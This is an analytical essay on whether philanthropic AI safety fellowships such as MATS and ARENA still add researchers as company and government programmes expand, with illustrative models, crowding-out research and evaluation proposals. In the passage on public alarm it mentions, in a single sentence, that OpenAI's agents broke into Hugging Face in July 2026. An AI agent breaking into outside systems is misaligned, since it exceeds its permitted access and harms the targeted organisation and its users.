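Applications to the Alignment Project suggest a much larger pool of potential researchers. In 2016 Karnofsky could find only a few organisations that focused on reducing AI risks, and nine years later 466 institutions applied for funding to study one part of the problem. That total includes universities, non-profits and companies, and grants of up to £1 million will attract people with little interest in the subject. But the recipients include well-established academics, among them economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford, so work on alignment no longer has to begin in an organisation connected to effective altruism.

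Companies have started to fund academics too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, runs an AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, one of them the California Institute of Technology, for work on detecting biological threats. A professor can now take much the same proposal to a government, an industry fund and a foundation.

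Donors helped to create some of this academic capacity. Open Philanthropy made its early grants to Stuart Russell's and Yoshua Bengio's groups to try to solve the chicken-and-egg problem that Dewey had described. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit and one of the Alignment Project's 60 grantees, and he sits on the project's advisory board. Philanthropists, governments and companies have contributed to funds that support work he started.

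A professor's group can therefore be both an alternative to philanthropic field-building and a recipient of it. If a group has three doctoral students, two on state funding and one on a foundation's grant, the foundation may have added more or fewer researchers than the one it funds. If the professor could have found other money for the third student, the foundation has added none. If its first grant is the reason the professor began to work on AI safety, it may deserve credit for all three. To judge whether its next grant will matter, the foundation needs to know what the professor would do without it, which it can't learn from the group's current list of funders.

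## When does a new employer programme make a philanthropic one less pivotal?

A new employer programme changes what a person could do if a foundation didn't pay for her fellowship place. She might once have stayed in her old job, but now she could become an Anthropic fellow.

### The value of one place

Suppose she has a probability p1 of entering AI safety if she takes the place, and p0 if she doesn't. Her work is worth v1 if she enters after the programme and v0 if she enters by another route. Some of the people a programme adds to the field will take jobs that others would have filled. Let d be the share who do, and r the value of the work the field loses from each person they displace. The value of the place is then

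(p1 − p0)(v1 − d·r) + p0(v1 − v0)

The first term, the entry effect, is the increase in her chance of entering, multiplied by the value of her work minus the expected loss from displacement. The second term, the direction effect, is the chance that she would have entered anyway, multiplied by the improvement in her work. The invented fellowship of 40 people described earlier is a special case with no displacement and no direction effect. Everyone entered after the fellowship, so p1 was 1, and employers raised p0 from 0.25 to 0.85.

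The values in the next example are also illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. In it, p1 is 0.8, d is 0.2, and v0 and r are both 1. Employer programmes raise p0 from 0.3 to 0.65.

| Quality of work after the programme (v1) | p0 | Entry effect | Direction effect | Value of the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as by the other route (1.0) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Same as by the other route (1.0) | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
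| Better (1.3) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Better (1.3) | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.195 | 0.36 |
| Worse (0.8) | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Worse (0.8) | 0.65 | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.04 |

If the programme doesn't change the quality of a participant's work, growth in employer programmes removes 70% of the value of the place. At $27,000 a place, roughly what MATS spends before housing, the cost of one additional researcher's worth of work rises from $67,500 to $225,000. If the programme makes her work 30% better, the cost rises only from about $42,000 to $75,000. The direction effect's share of the total also grows from 14% to 54%.

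However, the place's value falls by exactly 0.28 in all three cases. Each unit increase in p0 lowers that value by v0 − d·r, which doesn't depend on v1. So a programme with a strong direction effect loses as much value from employer growth as a programme with none, but it starts with more and has more left afterwards.

The direction effect can also be negative. A programme might steer someone towards a weak research agenda, or give her a less experienced mentor than she would have had at a company. When most participants would have entered the field anyway, a programme that makes their work somewhat worse can do more harm than good. Before the employers expanded, the programme in the example was worth running as long as its graduates' work was at least half as good as the work they would otherwise have done. After the expansion, their work has to be at least 85% as good.

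Employer programmes can also change v0. If her alternative used to be studying alone at home and is now four paid months with an experienced mentor, v0 has probably gone up. If it rises to 1.3, the better programme no longer has a direction effect, and the place is worth only about 0.17. But v0 could fall if the new route leads people into work that matters less, which depends on what employers choose to research.

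### Which applicants have gained an alternative

An employer programme raises p0 only for people it might accept. Anthropic's right-to-work and full-time rules, for example, exclude a talented programmer in Lagos and anyone who can only study part-time. An average p0 therefore hides large differences between applicants.

Suppose that half of a programme's participants still have a p0 of 0.3, while company fellowships have raised it to 0.75 for the other half. With the first set of values in the table, a place is worth 0.40 for each person in the first group and 0.04 for each person in the second, an average of 0.22. The programme could nearly double its value by giving every place to people without an alternative, provided it can find enough of them who would benefit as much.

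A new employer programme probably makes a philanthropic one less pivotal when both are competitive, because an applicant who impresses one selection committee will probably impress another. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of evidence on hiring and training, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If a philanthropic fellowship and Anthropic both rank the same person first, the donor is funding someone who could have joined Anthropic's programme instead.

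If Anthropic takes that person, however, the philanthropic fellowship can offer her place to the next applicant. Say the runner-up has a 70% chance of entering the field with the fellowship and 25% without it. The place is then worth 0.36, so Anthropic's expansion has reduced the donor's impact by only 0.04. The donor's loss in this case depends mostly on how good the runner-up is.

According to the same review, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that some programmes don't rate their runners-up highly. But its author also argues that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers facing thousands of applications have little time for each. If some promising people are therefore turned away more or less by chance, a fellowship that loses its first choice to a company may be able to replace her with someone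 nearly as good.

### More jobs can make training more valuable

So far the employers have only offered training. They also offer jobs, which affect d, the share of new entrants who displace someone.

Economists would treat this as a question of supply and demand. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, analyses how many jobs are created when one more person joins a labour market. The extra worker pushes pay down very slightly, so employers create jobs and some other workers leave for different industries. If a small fall in pay creates h jobs and causes s workers to leave, the newcomer displaces an average of d = s/(s + h) workers. When both sides respond equally, d is 0.5. In the paper's worked example, d is 0.2, so employers respond four times as strongly as workers do.

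Displacement varies greatly between occupations. Where the number of places is fixed, as in British medical training, one more entrant adds almost no jobs and d is close to 1. According to the analysis, d is probably above 0.5 in banking, where people can easily move to other industries. It is probably lower in charities, because people who strongly want to do charitable work don't leave when pay falls a little. d is lowest where an employer will hire anyone who meets a very high standard at any time, because each suitable recruit then adds nearly one job.

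Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, writes that new AI safety roles seem to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials, and concludes that the field doesn't look neglected at the level of jobs. That would suggest a high d. *Talent Constraints* forecasts that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the whole field's 1,100 full-time equivalents in the 2025 growth study. The forecast may double-count people who complete two fellowships, but the field still seems unlikely to create a job for every graduate.

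But an employer may get many applicants and find no more than one it wants to hire. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that general operations roles also attract hundreds of people, almost none of whom meet the organisations' expectations. If only one applicant is good enough and she turns down the job, it stays empty, so d is zero for her however many others applied.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of people running leading organisations in the field, who had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person enough background for a job outside technical research. A cheap course may therefore be all that an experienced civil servant still needs to work on AI policy. Frontier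 companies are unlikely to offer her a substitute, since most company fellowships are for technical researchers.

Employer growth raises the value of training when it creates more jobs than qualified people can fill. Suppose that jobs are scarce at first. A person has a 0.5 chance of entering the field with training (p1) and a 0.2 chance without it (p0), and a graduate who finds a job has a 0.8 chance of taking one that someone else would have filled (d). If all work is worth 1, a training place is worth only 0.06. Companies and governments then hire many more researchers, which raises p1 to 0.8 and p0 to 0.4, and reduces d to 0.1. The place is now worth 0.36, six times as much, although more people would have entered the field without it.

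A new employer programme is most likely to help philanthropic programmes that come early in the training sequence. A company fellowship that requires fluent Python competes with MATS for participants, but it also gives ARENA graduates somewhere to go. If the company can't fill its places, an introductory course that produces one more qualified applicant adds one more fellow. If the company already turns away hundreds of qualified people, the course adds none, because the shortage is in late-stage places or jobs.

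Supervision is probably the limiting step for technical research at the moment. *Talent Constraints* finds a strong supply of junior researchers and a shortage of senior ones who can mentor them, especially research managers. Training more junior researchers won't relieve this shortage for some years, and employer programmes may make it worse. If an Anthropic researcher has time to supervise three people and takes three Anthropic fellows, she can't also mentor at MATS. The donor-funded programme may lose value even if it keeps all its applicants. A foundation could respond by training research managers, who don't have to be outstanding researchers themselves.

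This kind of reasoning is easy to take too far. 80,000 Hours used to stress that someone else would probably do a job if you didn't, and later regretted the way it had done so. Its co-founder Ben Todd gave three reasons for caution in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). The employer may not find anyone else (a low d in the model), the first choice may be much better than the second (v1 well above r), and the person who misses out can do useful work elsewhere (a low r). Todd also apologised to readers whom the earlier advice might have discouraged from taking valuable jobs. A programme's counterfactual effect can be smaller than its direct effect and still be large, so the programme may still be worth funding.

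### Would a company have done the work anyway?

The model counts people, but a funder may also ask whether their work would have happened without them. A company has commercial reasons to make its products safer, because a dangerous failure can damage its reputation, bring lawsuits or lead to new regulation. It should therefore spend on safety until another dollar brings no more commercial benefit than a dollar spent making its AI systems more capable.

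Suppose that a foundation trains a researcher to stop AI agents from deleting users' files, and she publishes a method that works. Companies that were going to pay for this research themselves can now spend less on it, so total safety effort returns to roughly where it was. The foundation has mostly saved the companies money, some of which may go towards faster development. On this view, known as the equilibrium argument, funders should heavily discount any work that a company would do within a few months and prefer work with little commercial value, such as ambitious alignment research or ways to verify an international treaty.

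In the model, the argument lowers the value of the entry effect and raises the value of the direction effect. Suppose that 70% of the value of company-style research would have appeared soon anyway, so a funder should count that research as 0.3 instead of 1. With p1 at 0.8, p0 at 0.65 and d at 0.2, a place that trains people for such research is worth less than 0.04. If the programme leads participants to neglected research worth 0.9, and any people they displace would have done company-style work, the place is worth about 0.52. These numbers are invented, like the others, but they show why a funder who accepts the argument should care much more about what people will work on than about how many enter.

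A second version of the argument concerns public alarm. Visible failures make companies and governments take risks more seriously and do more safety work. That work prevents further visible failures, so concern fades and the effort falls back. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and the break-in probably gave the whole industry a stronger reason to invest in safety. If safety effort depends on alarm in this way, a donor who pays to prevent minor failures may only delay the response those failures would have caused. This version is much more speculative than the first. People may react too little or too late, and the mechanism doesn't help if the first serious warning is a catastrophe.

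Both versions assume that companies respond fairly reliably. Competition may instead push them to release the next model as soon as possible and put off safety work that would pay for itself only later. Even if a company would eventually do the work, a donor who gets it done two years earlier adds two years of protection, which could matter a great deal while models are improving quickly. Companies can also end up using safety methods more when those methods become cheaper.

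Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives another reason for doubt by distinguishing a developer that shares your concerns but is in a hurry from one that acts mainly because others are pressing it. The hurried developer will choose whatever reduces risk most for a given cost. A developer under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will try to satisfy them, and they may want measures that do little about the most serious risks. It then has no general safety budget to divide sensibly among the available methods. If an outside researcher develops an effective method that nobody is demanding, she hasn't replaced anything the company was about to do, but the company may not adopt her method.

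The essay also suggests that recruitment could change a company's behaviour, because valued employees can bargain for better safety decisions, if necessary by threatening to leave. If a philanthropic programme places enough people in a company who know what to ask for, it may increase how much the company is willing to spend on safety. The equilibrium argument leaves out this effect if it treats the company's willingness as fixed. The effect could be small, however, because a few junior researchers have little bargaining power.

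A funder has most reason to discount a grant's impact when a company has an obvious commercial need for the same work, the staff to do it and a plan to do it soon. There is much less reason to apply that discount to everything labelled "AI safety". Many projects are somewhere in between, and for those the funder has to guess how long the company would have taken to do the work.

### What economists have found about crowding out

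Economists have spent decades studying the similar question of whether people give less to charity when the government gives more. The simplest theory predicts that they will cut their gifts by exactly the amount the government contributes. If you care only about how much money a food bank has, and the government taxes you $100 to support it, you can donate $100 less, which leaves both you and the food bank with as much money as before.

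A grant fully displaces private donations only if donors care solely about the total given. Many also enjoy giving or want to be seen giving. A grant may even lead people to give more by suggesting that someone has checked the charity, an effect economists call crowding in.

James Andreoni reviews research, including his own, in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, an article for the National Bureau of Economic Research. An influential 1998 study by Abigail Payne estimated crowding out of about 50%, meaning that private donations fell by about half the amount of the government's grants. Andreoni and Payne later found about 75% among more than 8,000 American charities, and close to 100% among more than 13,000 in Canada. At 75%, a $1 million grant leaves a charity only $250,000 better off.

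In the American data, about 70% of the crowding out came from charities cutting back on fundraising once they had a grant. In Canada the share was 64%, and people who gave directly, rather than through events such as gala dinners, increased their giving.

A British study of more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005 found no crowding out overall. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith compared the change in income at charities that won with the change at charities that lost, some of which had very similar scores from the selection panel. This comparison helps separate the effect of a grant from other causes of giving, which is a serious problem in the research. After an earthquake, for example, governments and private donors both give more to relief charities, so it can look as if the grants attracted the donations. The lottery grants seemed to bring in other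 money, particularly for charities with incomes below £1 million, and the benefit lasted beyond the year of the award.

Estimates of how government support affects private donations depend heavily on the study method. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2016) combined earlier estimates and found that about two-thirds showed crowding out and one-third crowding in. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by an average of $0.64, while studies of real-world data found an average increase of $0.06.

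IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes an early experiment in which each participant divided money with an anonymous partner. Some participants started with $18 and their partner with $2, while others started with $15 and their partner with $5. A participant who cared only about the final amounts, and who would give at least $3 in the first case, should give exactly $3 less in the second. People in an experiment like this know exactly how much their partner has, but an ordinary donor may have no idea how much public money a charity receives. This could explain part of the gap between laboratory and real-world results.

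These percentages measure how donors and charities behaved, not how much good a foundation's money will do, so a foundation can't use them to decide how much to discount an AI safety fellowship. If every donor kept giving to MATS after Anthropic expanded, an economist would find no crowding out of donations, even if MATS now added far fewer people to the field. A foundation would be sensible to move its money elsewhere for that reason.

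Most of the studies in Andreoni's review concern grants to charities, but Anthropic runs its own fellowship instead of giving the money to MATS. The closest comparison is a government that provides a service itself. De Wit and Bekkers found that studies of such direct spending were more likely to show crowding out than studies of subsidies to organisations. Grants from the Alignment Project are more like the lottery grants, and may help a small research group persuade a foundation to support it.

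The donors are different too. Coefficient Giving employs people to find out what others are funding and tries to spend its money where it will do the most good, so it is closer to the donor in the simple theory, or to a participant in the laboratory, than to someone who buys a ticket to a gala dinner. Its grants to a fellowship could therefore fall further than the averages from real-world data suggest. Its total giving to the field need not fall. A study of 19 countries, described by IZA World of Labor, found that higher public spending on core welfare services tended to go with larger private donations in other areas. Similarly, a foundation might stop paying for a technical fellowship that companies now duplicate and use the money to train the policy staff and research managers the field is short of.

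## Do philanthropic programmes still change who works on AI safety?

A foundation deciding whether to keep funding a technical fellowship needs to know how likely the fellows would be to enter the field without it. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of this for any AI safety programme. Programmes do publish figures on what their graduates went on to do, and some ask graduates how much the training helped.

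### MATS alumni in 2024

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (methods for keeping an AI system safe even if it tries to misbehave). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working on AI capabilities.

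About 85 people didn't reply to the survey, so the true share of alumni working on alignment could be far from 78%. If none of those 85 worked on alignment, the share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, so the true share is more likely to be below 78% than above.

MATS also asked what difference the programme had made. Two-thirds of respondents had published alignment research since joining, most often as a post on the online forum LessWrong, and 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Because that figure combines the two answers, it counts people who saw a small chance that MATS had made the difference the same as those who were nearly sure. Ten per cent said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and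 14% said by one to six months. These answers don't show whether MATS changed who entered the field, because someone who would otherwise have written a different paper, or the same one a year later, might still have entered it.

Some respondents doubted that MATS had helped them. One probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without it, and wasn't sure the change was for the better. Another left feeling out of place in the AI safety community. One person who had been applying for safety jobs for years said, when asked about career plans, that they had begun to doubt their counterfactual impact.

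When these alumni trained, Anthropic had not yet opened its pilot fellowship, and UK AISI was much smaller. Someone whom MATS rejected in 2022 had few other ways to get paid while learning safety research, so the chance of working in safety without MATS (p0) was probably lower than it is now. If today's alumni gave the same answers, a donor should give MATS less credit.

### More recent results

By the start of 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows and reported that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded an organisation. Both percentages cover only alumni who graduated before 2025, according to a notice MATS sent to a conference mailing list. By September 2026, MATS counted 631 participants and reported that 75% worked in the field, apparently for all alumni.

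The fall from 80% to 75% is weak evidence that graduates are struggling. Nearly 30% of the 631 joined after the earlier count, and many of them have had little time to find a job. But most fellows go on to a funded extension of up to a year, and if MATS counts them as working in the field, some of the 75% are still supported by donors.

Alumni who start organisations may matter more than their share of all alumni suggests, because they create jobs for other people, while a graduate who joins Anthropic may take a job that someone else would have filled. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, says it almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because its founders got to know and trust one another there.

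MATS may also have surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. An unsigned analysis attributed to MATS (2026) and dated 10 May uses 106 of the 123 replies it describes. It reads like an internal document, but it isn't on MATS's website and its origin is unconfirmed. The summary of the survey, also attributed to MATS, lists 94% of respondents in the latest cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier companies. The groups could overlap, but it is hard to believe that every respondent worked at a frontier company. The frontier company column is probably mislabelled, so it can't show how many alumni those companies hired.

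If the survey is genuine, its most useful question was how MATS had helped. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, but 30 people mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV or a reference can get someone a job without making them better at it. If the employer would otherwise have hired an equally good person, the field gains nothing from that part of the programme.

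ARENA's results show that a programme's measured effect on careers depends heavily on when it surveys participants. On the last day of its May–June 2026 course, ARENA surveyed the 26 people who finished. Six had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six offers predated the course. Six others were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through the course or the London office that hosted it. ARENA calls these two people "counterfactual placements", though neither had a job yet. Of the 29 participants in the January–February course, four were in hiring processes, and one of them credited the course. Across both courses, three of 55 people were in hiring processes attributed to the course or its host office. That is a very small number, but few people find a job before their course ends.

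Some ARENA participants didn't need help entering the field, so ARENA can't count them as new researchers, though it may well have made them better ones. Eight of the 26 came to the summer course from AI safety jobs or other fellowships. ARENA also reported that four people on its sixth course had offers of full-time safety work, but that figure included offers to continue in such work.

BlueDot Impact makes the much larger claim that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of a course. It has more than 10,000 alumni, and a quarter of them would be more than 2,500 people, over twice the size of the whole field in the 2025 growth study. Either "impactful" must cover many jobs outside AI safety, or the rate must apply only to some courses. BlueDot has also taught biosecurity, which accounts for some of the difference.

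BlueDot Impact says on a job board that "hundreds" of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and UK AISI. The counts of safety staff in the earlier sections total about 260 for the three organisations. If both figures are roughly right, either BlueDot has taught most of the safety staff there, or many of its graduates there do other work. Some may also have taken the course after starting their jobs.

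### Why a survey can't show who would have entered anyway

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, reviewed the self-evaluations of 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship. Thomas-Walters found that none had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began.

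Even a survey that everyone answered would leave p0 unknown. Suppose that 80 of 100 alumni work in AI safety. If 30 of them would have done so anyway, the programme added 50 people, and if 65 would have, it added 15. The survey would show 80 in both cases. A programme that is better at choosing people who are already committed and able will have a higher placement rate, even if it teaches them nothing. LASR Labs, a London research programme, reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in the field, and the Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, reports 70%. The difference could come entirely from whom each programme selects.

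Thomas-Walters sees a sign of this in the 2024 MATS survey, where 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into alignment research. But they may have been willing to come unpaid because they thought they needed a mentor and couldn't get one anywhere else. In the same survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. Being willing to come unpaid shows that someone wanted the place, which is true of people with either a low or a high p0.

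Asking alumni what they would have done otherwise provides some evidence, but they have to guess. A MATS fellow can't know whether Anthropic would have accepted her if she had applied there instead. Alumni also know who is asking, and many are grateful, which may lead them to overstate the programme's effect.

The error can also be to underestimate a programme's effect. ARENA asked its summer participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone, and the average answer was 9.6 weeks, compared with five on the course. This suggests the course saved them about a month. But one participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all. If he would have given up after two weeks alone, the 9.6-week estimate greatly understates how much ARENA helped him.

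A survey of participants can't measure displacement either, because that requires asking employers whom they would have hired instead. According to Thomas-Walters, only 80,000 Hours comes close, reporting that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates the employer hadn't otherwise been considering. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done without the successful candidate. This would take a few minutes per hire and give an estimate of d, the share of graduates who displace someone.

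### Comparing applicants near the cut-off

Most of these programmes turn away far more people than they admit, and many score their applicants, so a much better study could compare the last few people to get in with the first few to miss out. The two groups should be very similar, so a large difference in their later careers probably comes from the programme. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) applies this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to all 35 public universities in Texas, using their cut-offs in test scores. Students who barely got in were 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree than those who barely missed out, and eventually earned 8% more.

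For AI safety, Thomas-Walters proposes checking who is working full-time in the field 18 months after the admissions decision. Much of this information is on LinkedIn, so the study wouldn't depend on survey responses. The programmes already hold the application scores, though they would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use them in research.

The share of near misses who enter the field would be a rough estimate of p0. It needs a correction because some rejected people get in later and some admitted people don't come. Let Y₁ be the share working in AI safety among applicants just above the cut-off and Y₀ the share just below it. Let D₁ and D₀ be the shares of each group who eventually take part. The effect of taking part is then

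(Y₁ − Y₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

In an invented example, 90% of the people just above the line attend, and 10% of those just below it get in on a later attempt. 78.5% of the upper group and 66.5% of the lower group end up in the field, a gap of 12 points. Dividing that gap by 0.8, the difference in attendance between the groups, gives an effect of 15 points. The correction matters because some people reapply. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, part of the same unconfirmed analysis, 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before.

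The main difficulty is sample size, because the more employers have reduced a programme's effect, the more people a study needs to detect any that remains. With p1 at 0.8, as in the earlier model, and p0 at 0.3, a simple comparison would have needed only about a dozen people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If employer programmes have raised p0 to 0.65, it would need about 135 in each group. A full regression discontinuity study would need more. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and ARENA finished with 26 people, so several programmes would have to combine their data.

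The method would also be awkward to apply to MATS. According to the unsigned analysis, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and roughly the top 600 by score reached the final stage. Mentors then ranked the finalists themselves and almost never chose those with the lowest scores, so people just above the cut-off were hardly more likely to become fellows than those just below it. The 63 people on the waiting list would make a better comparison group.

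Ryan Kidd of MATS raised other objections in reply to Thomas-Walters and to a commenter who wanted MATS to choose some fellows by lottery. He said MATS tries to speed up careers and expects that some placements would have happened anyway. He added that mentors choose their own fellows and wouldn't accept a lottery, and that results would take 6 to 18 months, while he thinks AI may be only a few years from human level. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but a study of past applicants wouldn't affect admissions, and it could measure speed by comparing how long each group took to find a first safety job.

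A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short training camps, thought the study would look at the wrong people. In his experience, the best three participants in a group of 15 often matter more than the other 12 combined, and they are nowhere near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters, replying to someone else with a similar concern, argued that outstanding applicants are the most likely to enter the field anyway. That is probably true, but a small effect on an exceptional person can still be worth more than a large effect on an average one. If the exceptional person's work is worth ten times as much, raising their chance of entering by five percentage points is worth more than raising the average person's by 30.

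It is also hard to predict who will be exceptional. Thomas-Walters cites a writer called LawrenceC, who compared a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who turned out strongest had early ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average". Some of the most valuable people may therefore be close to the cut-off after all.

Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published such a study. In January 2024, Chris Clay, who had assembled a dataset of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, asked for someone to work out how many would have entered the field anyway, but apparently no one did. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, and aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

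The most useful version would compare applicants from different years who narrowly missed a place. If 30% of those from 2023 had entered the field within 18 months and 65% of those from 2025 had, that would be good evidence that the programmes had become less decisive. The researchers should also record where each person trained instead, because donors fund Astra but not Anthropic's fellowship. A foundation that pays for both MATS and Astra would badly underestimate its own effect if it counted people who missed MATS and joined Astra together with those who joined Anthropic's fellowship.

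### Do employers replace these programmes or recruit from them?

Without such a study, the best available evidence is what employers and applicants do. Employers do hire people whose training donors helped to fund. Joseph Bloom, who leads the model transparency team at UK AISI, is a former MATS fellow, as are Nina Panickssery, Johannes Treutlein and Dan Valentine at Anthropic. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and UK AISI among the destinations of people who had been through its programmes that year.

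These are examples that the programmes chose to advertise. Neither the companies nor UK AISI appears to publish the share of its safety recruits who came through a philanthropic programme. If that share were 60%, withdrawing donors' money could leave them short of staff, at least for a while, whereas at 10% it would have little effect on them.

The programmes work hard to meet employers' needs. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, including some from companies and government bodies, to learn how to prepare its fellows for jobs. ARENA teaches people to test AI models with Inspect, UK AISI's software, and has hosted talks by the institute's staff. A graduate can therefore join UK AISI already knowing some of its tools, at no cost to the taxpayer.

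Company fellowships have not obviously reduced demand for philanthropic ones. Applications to ARENA rose from about 280 for its sixth course to 370 for its seventh and 571 for its eighth, while Anthropic's programme was growing quickly. However, these totals are weak evidence about whether the strongest candidates still apply. If Anthropic took the best 30 people in ARENA's pool, ARENA might still have more than 500 applicants but a noticeably weaker class.

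Declined offers would be better evidence. ARENA reports that nine of the 34 people it selected for its January course and eight of the 35 it selected for its summer course couldn't attend because of "personal circumstances". These figures don't show a growing loss to employers, although a better offer could be one of those circumstances. The summer figures are also unreliable, because ARENA says elsewhere in the report that it made only 30 offers. No programme seems to publish how many people turned it down for a company's fellowship, or how many did both.

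Kidd argues that people who join MATS presumably have nowhere better to go, because a full-time offer from UK AISI or a leading non-profit would pay more and carry more prestige. This is good reason to think that few fellows turned down a permanent safety job. But some might have found such a job six months later, so it doesn't show that they would have stayed out of the field without MATS. The argument is also less convincing for Anthropic's fellowship, which pays three times as much per week as MATS. If many MATS fellows could have chosen either programme, they must have preferred something about MATS. If few could, MATS is mostly training people who never applied to Anthropic or weren't admitted, and it makes more difference to who works on AI safety than the size of Anthropic's programme would suggest.

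This evidence would be easy to gather. Programmes could ask applicants where else they had applied and check later where they went. Employers could add a question about previous training to their application forms.

### Are donors paying for company recruitment?

If companies hire many of these graduates, donors may be paying for something the companies could easily afford. Donors spend $27,000 or more on a MATS fellow, whom Anthropic can then hire without paying the roughly $125,000 that a place in its own fellowship costs. MATS also selects about 120 fellows from 2,200 applicants, which saves companies from doing that screening themselves or paying a recruiter to do it.

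MATS's relationship with its mentors makes the complaint stronger. Kidd describes mentors, rather than fellows, as MATS's main client, and many mentors work for frontier companies. A company researcher gets a carefully chosen junior colleague for 12 weeks, at donors' expense, and can see how good she is before anyone offers her a job. If she does well, her mentor's employer is well placed to hire her.

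A similar question is whether donors subsidise the OpenAI fellows hosted by Constellation, a non-profit. If OpenAI pays the full cost of hosting them, donors lose nothing and Constellation may have more to spend on its other work. If OpenAI pays less, donors are covering part of the budget of a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. Hosting the fellows could also keep out researchers who have no employer to pay for their desks, if space is short.

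MATS's defenders can reply that the companies contribute too, since MATS doesn't pay its mentors. If a researcher on $400,000 a year gives a fellow half a day a week for 12 weeks, her time is worth about $9,000, a third of what donors spend on the stipend and computing. Senior mentors are also so scarce that a foundation might not be able to buy the same supervision at any reasonable price. Some mentors might not volunteer without the chance to spot future colleagues.

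Many graduates never work for a frontier company, and a programme can't easily know which ones will. MATS alumni have gone to non-profits, universities and governments, and have founded their own organisations. Companies may also be reluctant to pay for general training, because fellows can take their new skills to a competitor. If donors waited for companies to pay for all the training that might benefit them, some of these people would never be trained.

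A grant can do good even if a company profits from it. If a donor spends $27,000 and Anthropic gains a capable safety researcher who would otherwise have stayed in advertising, the donor may have got excellent value, even if Anthropic got better value. But the donor has wasted the money if Anthropic would have found and trained the same researcher itself. The complaint is therefore most serious when p0 is high, and it has become more serious as companies have offered hundreds of paid fellowships, which shows that they are willing to train people.

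A foundation could keep supporting the programmes while asking companies to pay more. MATS could charge employers a fee for each graduate they hire, as a recruitment agency would, and Constellation could charge companies the full price for desks and administration. Fees would also show how much employers value the training. If Anthropic refused to pay a fee of even $10,000 for a MATS graduate, it would probably be confident of finding someone equally good without MATS. But a programme that relied on such fees would earn nothing from a graduate who started a non-profit, and would have a reason to prefer applicants companies wanted to hire.

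## What do companies and government institutes choose to research?

An independent programme can direct researchers to neglected questions only if companies and government institutes neglect some. The usual way to look for these gaps is to count what those employers publish. A 2024 study that counted company papers also predicted which gaps would last, but two years later part of that prediction looks wrong.

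### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on "safe AI development", meaning technical work on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accident or misuse. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

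The researchers settled on 11 categories after reading earlier research agendas and consulting experts. They then went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. This gave them 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, and they put each in the category that fitted best.

| Category | Papers | Share | What the researchers try to do |
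|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Work out what a model's internal numbers represent |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Make systems behave acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies |
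| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Get models to report what they "believe" |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Find kinds of AI that are safer from the start |
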